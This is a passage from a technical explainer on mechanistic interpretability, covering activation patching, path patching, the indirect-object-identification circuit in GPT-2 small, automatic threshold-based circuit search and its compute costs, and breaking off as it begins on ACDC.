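# Automated circuit discovery in transformers: the cost of path patching and how pruning shrinks the search for minimal circuits

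## Circuits, contrasting prompts and causal interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of the work on language models has gone into finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network, often a few dozen components, that accounts for how the network does one particular task. Researchers find circuits by changing what one component contributes, checking whether the output changes, and repeating this for the next component. Path patching, a widely used method, tests one connection at a time, which takes a great deal of computation in large models. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) proposed Accelerated Path Patching, which uses a quick pruning score to discard most of the candidate components and runs path patching only on the rest.

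### Transformers and circuits

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. These running vectors make up the residual stream. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds take the residual stream as their input and add their result back to it, so nothing overwrites what earlier layers put there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express this as a sum:

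$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the terms in the sum are what each layer's attention heads and MLP added. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

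An attention head first computes a set of weights, the attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on the others. It then takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds it to the residual stream. The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can experiment on a single head by replacing its output and leaving the layer's other heads unchanged. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the usual test subject in this field, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

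The whole computation forms a directed graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. Because every component adds to the same residual stream, an edge can run from a head to any head in any later layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines a circuit as a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ of the network graph $G = (V, E)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. The nodes can be neurons, heads, whole layers or learned features, depending on how much detail the researcher wants. Andersen and colleagues search over attention heads only.

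Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also include minimality in the definition of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), however, observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient for the task, without claiming that no smaller circuit would be.

### Indirect object identification

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for" should continue with "Mary". Predicting this word is called indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* partly because a short procedure solves it: collect the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

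They then found heads in GPT-2 small that roughly follow this procedure. Duplicate token heads operate at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position.

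This account leaves out the MLPs. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first together. A circuit made only of attention heads therefore describes how information moves between words but doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

To find out which heads matter, researchers need to compare the original prompt, called the clean prompt, with an altered one, called the corrupted prompt. In the running example, the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". It has the same grammar, topic and length as the clean prompt, but no name repeats, so it gives no strong reason to prefer "Mary" to "John".

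The usual measure of the model's success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. In an invented example, "Mary" gets a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5 on the clean prompt, a difference of 3.5. On the corrupted prompt "Mary" gets 13.5 and "John" 13.0, a difference of 0.5. Raising *e* to the logit difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John" on the clean prompt and 1.6 times as likely on the corrupted one. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, close to the invented clean value, with the correct name ahead in 99.3% of cases.

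The probability of the correct name alone would be a less clear measure. Other words compete for the blank, so this probability averaged only 49% in the same test, and it changes whenever those words become more or less likely. The logit difference excludes them. It can also expose components that work against the correct answer, which is why Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

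### Activation patching

Activation patching combines the two prompts in one computation. For a single head it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of the head.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but at the chosen head insert the stored output in place of the one the head has just computed.
3. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, and read off the logit difference.

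The researcher then restores the head and repeats the procedure for the next one. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.3, and the two prompts' logit differences are 3.0 apart, the head accounts for 1.2 of that gap, or 40%. If nothing changes, the head may carry no information about the repeated name, it may carry information that no later component uses, or another component may be compensating for it. If the logit difference increases, the head was pushing towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small and called them negative name movers. They speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

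Heimersheim and Nanda call the version above noising. It puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a head is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If a later component needs both head A and head B, noising either one breaks the behaviour and so identifies both, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact.

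The second case occurs in real models. The IOI circuit contains backup name mover heads, which take over when researchers disable the regular ones. Backup components tend to compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original head can still be detected but looks less important than it is.

Researchers could also replace the head's output with zeros, which requires no corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score text by human preference, uses zeroing when there is no contrasting pair. A corrupted prompt keeps the activations closer to what the model normally encounters and makes the question more specific. Heimersheim and Nanda give the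 example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This will find components that distinguish the two politicians but miss any that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both prompts.

The same limit applies to IOI, where the choice of corruption affects which heads can be found. In GPT-2, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so if the prompts differ only in the second "John", every activation before that word is identical in the two runs and patching there has no effect. Wang and colleagues' circuit nevertheless includes previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it. They could detect these heads because their corrupted sentences replace all three names with unrelated ones. Andersen and colleagues print the "Alex" version as their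 example, but the dataset command in their appendix appears to replace all three names as well. The single change is easier to follow and is enough for illustration here, but it would be a poor choice when searching for the complete circuit.

### Direct and indirect effects

The theory behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Here, aspirin is the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models, with an edit to the text as the treatment and a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.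 Effects are easier to isolate in a model than in a patient because researchers can run the model on the same sentence with and without the edit.

Their subject was gender bias. In their worked example, a language model that had read "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined three effects of such an edit:

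- The total effect is the change in the output when the text changes and everything in the model responds. They measured it as a proportion, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The direct effect is the change when the text changes but the mediator keeps its original value.
- The indirect effect is the change when the text stays as it was but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the edited text.

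Activation patching measures the indirect effect. In the IOI example, using differences rather than proportions, the total effect of the corruption is 0.5 − 3.5 = −3.0, and the indirect effect through the patched head is 2.3 − 3.5 = −1.2. Path patching measures a narrower effect, that of one head on a chosen later component.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used a different set of sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and intervened on the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten well-chosen heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 together. This is encouraging for the search for small circuits, but ten heads can match the total partly because many of the heads left out reduce the effect.

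A small linear model shows what an indirect effect consists of. Let $x$ be 1 if the sentence repeats a name and 0 if it does not, let $z$ be the activation of a head, and let $y$ be the logit difference:

$$z = a x + c, \qquad y = b z + d x + e$$

Switching from the clean prompt to the corrupted one changes $x$ from 1 to 0. The head's activation changes by $-a$, and that change alone moves the output by $-ab$. This indirect effect is the product of how much the input changes the head and how much the head changes the output. The direct effect is $-d$, and the total is $-(ab + d)$. With $a = 2$, $b = 0.6$ and $d = 1.8$, the indirect, direct and total effects are −1.2, −1.8 and −3.0, as in the example above.

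We can add two more heads, B and C, to this example and call the original head A. Suppose $y = 0.6 z_A + 0 z_B + 3 z_C + 1.8x - 2.5$, which again gives 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one.

| Head | Activation on clean prompt | Activation on corrupted prompt | Output change per unit of activation | Effect of patching | Effect of setting to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
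| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3.0 |

Head B responds more strongly to the repeated name than any other head, but nothing downstream uses the result. Head C strongly influences the output, but patching cannot reveal this because C's activation is the same on both prompts. A quick score based only on how much activations differ between prompts would rank B first, while one based only on influence on the output would rank C first. Patching identifies A, but it requires a separate run of the model for every head.

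In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, or equivalently, noising and denoising give the same answer. Transformers are not linear, and the sum fails in the either-or case of the backup heads. To their surprise, Vig and colleagues found that it held approximately for the attention heads they examined. But the separate indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons at once. On this evidence, which covers a single kind of behaviour, testing components one at a time seems to work better for heads than for neurons.

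### The other four tasks

Andersen and colleagues test their method on IOI and four other tasks, each with its own clean and corrupted prompts. In the greater-than task, "The war lasted from 1873 to 18" should continue with a number above 73. The corrupted prompt changes the first year to 1801, which makes nearly any ending acceptable. The logit difference compares the valid endings with the invalid ones.

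The gendered pronouns task uses the prompt "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", where the expected word is "she" and the wrong answer is "he". The corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person". The word "So" is included only to keep the two prompts the same length.

Induction means continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", the model should finish the name with "aire". The corrupted prompt ends in "Tr", the start of "Tristan", and the logit difference is the logit of "aire" minus the logit of "istan".

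In the docstring task, the model receives a Python function and the beginning of its docstring, the description under the function's first line. The docstring lists the function's arguments in order, and the model has to predict the next one, which is "size" in the example. The corrupted version changes argument names in the function and the docstring so that they no longer match. The logit difference compares the logit of "size" with that of the highest-scoring wrong name.

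## How path patching finds a circuit

Activation patching measures a head's total effect on the answer across all routes, so it cannot show which later components the head acts on. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI study to separate these routes. Path patching measures how much one head, the sender, affects the output through one chosen later component, the receiver.

### The four passes

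The receiver is either the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The head computes a query from the vector at the position it writes to, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can attend to. The match between the query and a key sets the attention weight, and the value is the information the head moves to the position it writes to. A researcher who patches only the query therefore learns which earlier heads influence where the receiver attends.

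For one sender and one receiver, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head held at its stored clean output. Record the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
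4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender left alone. Insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it compute as usual, and read off the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The first two passes can be reused for every sender, but the last two must be repeated for each new sender-receiver pair.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass is called freezing. Without freezing, the corrupted sender would change the outputs of heads between it and the receiver, and those changes would reach the receiver too. Freezing blocks every route through another head, but not routes through MLPs, which Wang and colleagues recompute. A "direct" effect here therefore means one that doesn't pass through another attention head.

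The fourth pass is needed because heads frozen in the third pass cannot respond to changes in the receiver. It also restores the sender to its clean value, so the measurement excludes the sender's effects through other routes. When the receiver is the final residual stream, no heads come after it, so the fourth pass only converts the recorded vector into logits.

A small invented model shows the difference from activation patching. An early head has activation $s$, a later head has activation $n$, and the logit difference is $y$:

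$$n = 0.9s + 0.7, \qquad y = 0.1s + n + 0.8$$

The early head's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Intervention | $s$ | $n$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | |
| Activation patching of the early head | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Path patching from the early head to the logits | 0 | 2.5 (frozen) | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Path patching from the early head to the later head | 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.8 |

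Nine-tenths of the early head's effect runs through the later head. The two path effects add up to the total because this model is linear.

Path patching still doesn't isolate a complete path. Once the receiver changes in the fourth pass, the change spreads to the output along every path that leads on from it. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes measuring one whole path at a time, from the input to the logits, by passing along only the change that belongs to that path. Its search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The two methods agree far better on which components matter than on how they connect, and this disagreement matters less for a search that only has to return a list of heads.

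### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from a single sender and receiver to any set of paths through a network. Their main device is to rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

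$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each occurrence its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Suppose a researcher believes that $f_1$ doesn't use what $f_0$ computes. Only $x_3$ passes through both, so the researcher can test this by setting $x_3$ to the corrupted input, leaving the other three clean, and checking whether the output changes.

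A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The important paths receive the clean input $x$ and all the others receive the corrupted input $x'$, which gives an output $G_H(x, x')$. With $\delta$ as any measure of the distance between two outputs, the score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(G(x),\, G_H(x, x'))\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(G(x),\, G(x'))\right]}$$

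The score is 100% if corrupting the supposedly unimportant paths changes nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt everything outside the explanation and check whether anything changes, whereas Wang and colleagues corrupt one path and look for a drop in performance. Because the score is a single number for a whole explanation, researchers can use it to compare rival explanations of the same behaviour.

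One test of path patching looked at induction in a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In the standard account, a previous token head marks each word with the word before it, and an induction head later uses those marks to find what followed the current word last time. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads did. Adding more paths in stages raised the figure to 73.5%. Some of the gain came from allowing for a second, cruder behaviour in one of the heads, which seems to make any word that has already appeared more likely to appear again.

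A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but the set may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour determined by a majority vote among several identical components. Any majority of these components explains the output perfectly, even though the others also contribute to the vote. The framework also requires a hypothesis to test, and the researchers built theirs largely by inspecting attention patterns.

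### Searching backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working back from the output towards the input. At each step they used path patching to find the heads that influence the current receivers, examined what those heads do, and then made them the receivers for the next step. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The logits were the first receiver. Of the 144 heads, only a few had a large direct effect at the last word of the prompt. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The first three are the name movers. To confirm that they copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average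 head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", so they made the name movers' queries the receiver. They left out the values, which seemed to just copy the name, and the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out, and these are called the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four paths together made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Further experiments showed that these heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

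The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they must read information that other heads wrote there. Path patching to their values identified four more heads. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Path patching to the induction heads' keys then identified the previous token heads they rely on, 2.2 and 4.11.

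Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads, the backup name movers, while checking for heads they had missed. They disabled all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first step with those heads still disabled and found eight backup name movers with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

| Class | Heads | Receiver that led to them |
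|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads |
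| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, with the name movers disabled |

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on corrupted prompts, the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

At each step of the search, researchers had to judge which input and which word position to patch, and how large an effect had to be before a head counted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) followed the same steps in *The Same But Different* and still found much the same circuit in GPT-2 small, and a largely similar one in a Chinese model of the same size trained on entirely different text. The Chinese model had no negative name movers, but it had a head that suppresses the repeated name.

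However, averaging over prompts can hide differences between them. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the repeated name comes either first ("John and Mary … John") or second ("Mary and John … John"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2 handles the two orders differently. The circuit relies on identifying the second item in a pair such as "John and Mary" only when the repeated name comes first. A single IOI circuit may therefore combine two different circuits.

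### Automatic path patching

Repeating this work by hand for five tasks and several models would take a long time, so Andersen and colleagues use a version that runs without supervision:

1. Path patch from every head to the logits, and put the heads that pass a set of thresholds on a list of receivers.
2. Take one receiver off the list and add it to the circuit.
3. Path patch from every head in an earlier layer to that receiver, and apply the thresholds to the results.
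4. Add the heads that pass to the list, unless they are already on it or in the circuit. Return to step 2 and stop when the list is empty.

The search always ends because each head can enter the circuit only once. It returns a set of heads but not their roles. It identifies a receiver only by its layer and head number, so it cannot target queries, keys or values separately, unlike Wang and colleagues' method.

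Andersen and colleagues credit this iterative procedure to Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, which seems too generous. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, but they applied this rule to a single round of activation patching. When they swapped one name for the other, the rule found only one of the three name movers, and they concluded that finding the whole circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Ruochen Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper doesn't describe automatic thresholds either and follows Wang and colleagues' manual steps, though the two Zhang papers would be easy to mix up because Ruochen Zhang is also an author of the APP paper. Most likely, Andersen and colleagues combined Zhang and Nanda's threshold idea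 with Wang and colleagues' backward search.

For each receiver, let $X$ be the table of patching scores for all earlier heads, and $x_{i,j}$ the score of head $j$ in layer $i$. A head passes the importance threshold if

$$|x_{i,j}| - |\bar{X}| > K \cdot \mathrm{SD}(X)$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the mean score, $\mathrm{SD}(X)$ is the standard deviation, and $K$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. Taking the absolute value of the score lets in heads that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. For a sender in layer $l_s$ of a model with $H$ heads per layer, a slightly larger constant replaces $K$:

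$$K' = K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{l_s H}}$$

In GPT-2 small, where $H$ is 12, this adds 0.58 in the first layer and 0.17 in the last (counting layers from one). Andersen and colleagues justify this by saying that scores are noisier in early layers and that heads further from the receiver should meet a stricter standard. The formula fits the first reason better because it depends only on the sender's layer. A head in the first layer has the same threshold whether the receiver is one layer away or eleven.

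The importance threshold is relative, so heads can pass it even when no earlier head affects the receiver. The scores are then all close to zero, but some will still be large compared with the others. If the scores were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, between 11% and 24% of them would pass at $K = 1$, depending on the layer, and fewer than 1% at $K = 2.5$. Each head added by chance becomes a receiver and can bring in more. To prevent this, Andersen and colleagues add a floor, $\epsilon$. The search adds no heads for a receiver unless at least one of its scores exceeds $\epsilon$.

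### How much the thresholds decide

Andersen and colleagues tried four values of $K$ and four of $\epsilon$, giving 16 settings for each task and model. They judge each circuit by its restored performance, the percentage of the full model's average logit difference that remains when every head outside the circuit takes its corrupted activation. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the 16 settings gave these circuits, with restored performance in brackets:

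| Floor $\epsilon$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 115 heads (114%) | 112 (112%) | 46 (111%) | 27 (106%) |
| 0.002 | 115 (114%) | 112 (112%) | 46 (111%) | 27 (106%) |
| 0.01 | 34 (113%) | 31 (110%) | 25 (105%) | 21 (97%) |
| 0.02 | 23 (94%) | 19 (53%) | 18 (41%) | 13 (27%) |

The same algorithm, model and task can therefore yield 13 heads that barely do the task or 115 heads that make up most of the model. A figure above 100% means that the heads left out were, on balance, lowering the logit difference. Across most of the table, using fewer heads has a fairly small effect on the percentage, and going from 115 heads to 21 lowers it by only 17 points. The effect is much larger in the bottom row, where the floor is highest and raising $K$ from 1 to 1.5 removes a net four heads and lowers the percentage by 42 points.

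Results differ on other tasks. For greater-than, circuits range from 8 heads to 101, but restored performance rises only from 80% to 91%. In the induction task, the result depends almost entirely on the floor. At either of the two higher floors, the search returns 8 heads that restore 49%, whatever the value of $K$. At the lower floors, the smallest circuit has 22 heads and restores 93%. For gendered pronouns, a larger circuit can restore less performance. One setting finds 9 heads that restore 97%, and another finds 103 heads that restore 79%.

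Andersen and colleagues' rule for choosing among the 16 circuits is to take the smallest one that restores at least 75% or, if none does, to look for the best performance at a small size. This gives 21 heads for IOI, 8 for greater-than and 22 for induction. But the paper doesn't always follow this rule. Its gendered pronouns circuit has 5 heads and restores 74.74%, although the 9-head circuit easily meets the threshold. No docstring circuit reaches 75%, and the paper uses a 46-head circuit in its comparison with pruning and a 36-head circuit elsewhere. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model, it uses circuits of 221 and 121 heads that restore 73% and 61%, although a 721-head circuit restored 83%.

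Some of these exceptions are sensible, because a circuit of 721 heads would explain very little and a quarter of a percentage point is a poor reason to reject a circuit of five heads. But the exceptions show that someone still has to weigh size against performance after the automatic search finishes.

### Manual and automatic circuits

Andersen and colleagues also searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by hand and compared them with the automatic ones:

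| Task | Manual circuit | Automatic circuit | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15 heads (76%) | 21 heads (97%) | 14 |
| Greater-than | 8 (72%) | 8 (80%) | 6 |
| Gendered pronouns | 7 (80%) | 5 (75%) | 4 |
| Induction | 14 (86%) | 22 (93%) | 13 |
| Docstring | 23 (41%) | 36 (60%) | 22 |

For IOI, induction and docstring, the automatic search found all but one of the manual heads and added between 7 and 14 others. Performance improved with the additions, so they are probably not just noise. The match was worse for the two smallest circuits. For gendered pronouns, the search missed three of the seven manual heads, and its circuit performed slightly worse. Across all five tasks, it found 59 of the 67 manual heads and added 33.

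The comparison somewhat favours the automatic search, because Andersen and colleagues chose each automatic circuit from 16 candidates partly for its performance. The manual search is also an imprecise benchmark. Andersen and colleagues' manual IOI circuit has 15 heads and Wang and colleagues' has 26, even though both groups worked backwards through the same model on the same task.

Andersen and colleagues nevertheless treat the automatic circuits as the ground truth when they judge faster methods. They report each method's recall (the share of the reference circuit's heads that it finds) and precision (the share of the heads it finds that belong to the reference circuit). A fast search that returned exactly their manual IOI circuit would have 93% precision but only 67% recall.

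## What the search costs and how the cost grows

Each step of the automatic search takes little compute because it runs the model only a few times on short prompts. The full search takes a lot of compute because it has many steps, and the number of steps depends on how many heads the model has and how many of them the search accepts as receivers.

### Counting the tests

Let a test be one measurement of one sender's effect through one receiver, in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, counting layers from zero. In the first round the receiver is the logits and every head is a possible sender, so the search makes $LH$ tests. A receiver in layer $l$ can only have senders in the $l$ earlier layers, so it adds $Hl$ tests. In Andersen and colleagues' algorithm, every head that enters the circuit becomes a receiver once. For a circuit $C$ in which head $r$ is in layer $l_r$, the total is therefore

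$$T = LH + H\sum_{r \in C} l_r$$

Suppose a search in GPT-2 small accepted exactly the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for IOI. The formula then gives these counts:

| Receivers | Number | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 144 |
| Heads in layers 0 to 4 | 5 | 108 |
| Heads in layers 5 to 8 | 8 | 612 |
| Heads in layers 9 to 11 | 13 | 1,548 |
| Total | 27 | 2,412 |

Receivers in later layers need more tests, from none for a head in layer 0 to 132 for a head in layer 11. Half of the circuit's heads are in the last three layers, so those layers account for 64% of the tests.

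The cost also depends on the thresholds, because they decide how many heads become receivers. The loosest setting for IOI in GPT-2 small returned 115 heads. If those heads were spread evenly over the layers, the search would need about 7,700 tests. The most it could ever need, after the first round, is one test for every pair of heads in different layers:

$$H^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the four models that Andersen and colleagues study. The layer and head counts come from the models' published configurations, and the other figures are calculated. The last two columns are rough estimates for a whole search, based on the sizes of the path patching circuits that Andersen and colleagues compare with pruning and assuming that the receivers are spread evenly over the layers.

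| Model | Layers × heads | First round | Cross-layer pairs | Estimated tests, IOI | Estimated tests, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 9,504 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 × 14 | 336 | 54,096 | 10,300 | 3,200 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 | 720 | 252,000 | 68,300 | 24,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 296,352 | 84,300 | 4,600 |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. GPT-2 large has five times as many heads as GPT-2 small and about 27 times as many pairs. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of the number of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 large but only 18% more pairs.

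How much the number of tests grows with model size depends on the task. The IOI circuit grows from 21 heads in GPT-2 small to 221 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the number of tests rises 55-fold. The induction circuit shrinks from 22 heads to 10, and the number of tests only triples. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads in the model if the circuit stays the same size, and with the square of that number if the circuit takes up the same share of the heads.

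### From tests to hours

The search does the clean and corrupted runs only once. Each first-round test then takes one forward pass (a complete run of the model on the full set of prompts), and each later test takes two. The 26-head example therefore takes 2 + 144 + 2 × 2,268 = 4,682 passes.

Andersen and colleagues use 100 prompts per task, and their IOI prompts are 21 tokens long. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so the example requires about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A GPU (the kind of processor that runs these models) that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 24 seconds. In practice the search would take longer because small models rarely use a GPU's full capacity, but a single search in GPT-2 small is clearly feasible.

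The same calculation for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, gives about 15 hours. The search requires 2,200 times as much computation because it makes about 35 times as many tests and each pass requires about 60 times as much computation. Testing every pair would take 53 hours.

Longer prompts and finer-grained tests multiply these figures. The docstring prompts are 52 tokens long, so each pass takes about two and a half times as much computation as for IOI. Andersen and colleagues found that the docstring task consistently needed the most computation, partly because of this length. Treating a receiver's query, key and value inputs separately, as Wang and colleagues did, triples the number of possible tests. Patching each token position separately would multiply that number again by the number of tokens.

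Choosing thresholds may multiply the computation more than any other factor. Andersen and colleagues' results for ordinary path patching cover 320 searches, across four models, five tasks and 16 threshold settings. The loosest settings account for most of the computation because they accept the most receivers. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the 16 circuits contain 784 heads in total, compared with 21 in the circuit the researchers chose.

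### What caching and batching save

The counts above assume that the program caches the clean and corrupted runs, meaning it stores them for reuse. It could also cache the third pass, which is the same for every receiver because it freezes every head except the sender. The first round runs this pass for every sender, so a program that saved the residual stream at every layer could reuse the results for the rest of the search. The example would then need 2,414 passes instead of 4,682.

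This second saving takes a lot of memory. For 100 IOI prompts at 32-bit precision, the stored vectors would take about 5 gigabytes in GPT-2 small and 135 gigabytes in GPT-2 large. The larger figure exceeds the memory of a single A100, a common data-centre GPU.

The last pass can also start at the receiver, because nothing before the receiver has changed. Averaged over all pairs, this pass computes just over a third of the layers.

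Researchers could also greatly reduce the computation in a threshold sweep by saving each receiver's score table and reusing it for all 16 settings, because the search applies its thresholds after the table is complete. Anything that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one, so the circuit from the loosest setting would contain all the others. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the whole sweep would then require computing 115 score tables rather than 784.

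Andersen and colleagues appear not to have shared scores in this way, at least for GPT-2 large. With the floor $\epsilon$ at 0.002, raising $K$ from 2 to 2.5 increased their docstring circuit from 122 heads to 572, which cannot happen if both settings use the same scores. Either the two searches used different samples of prompts or the table contains an error. If the samples differed, the choice of 100 prompts can change the circuit a great deal.

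Batching processes many prompts, or many senders, in one pass. This shortens the run time because it uses more of the GPU at once, but the number of arithmetic operations stays the same. Researchers can also split the tests for one receiver across several GPUs, since no test depends on another's result.

Caching and batching reduce the computation or time each test takes, but not the number of separate interventions. The number of pairs to test still grows with the square of the number of heads. Corrupting two connections in the same pass would halve the number of passes, but it would give only their joint effect. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that this is generally not the sum of the two separate effects.

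### ACDC and the number of edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) proposed another automatic search, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Andersen and colleagues' search starts with an empty circuit and adds heads. ACDC starts with the whole network and removes edges:

1. Choose the graph of components, the task and a threshold $\tau$.
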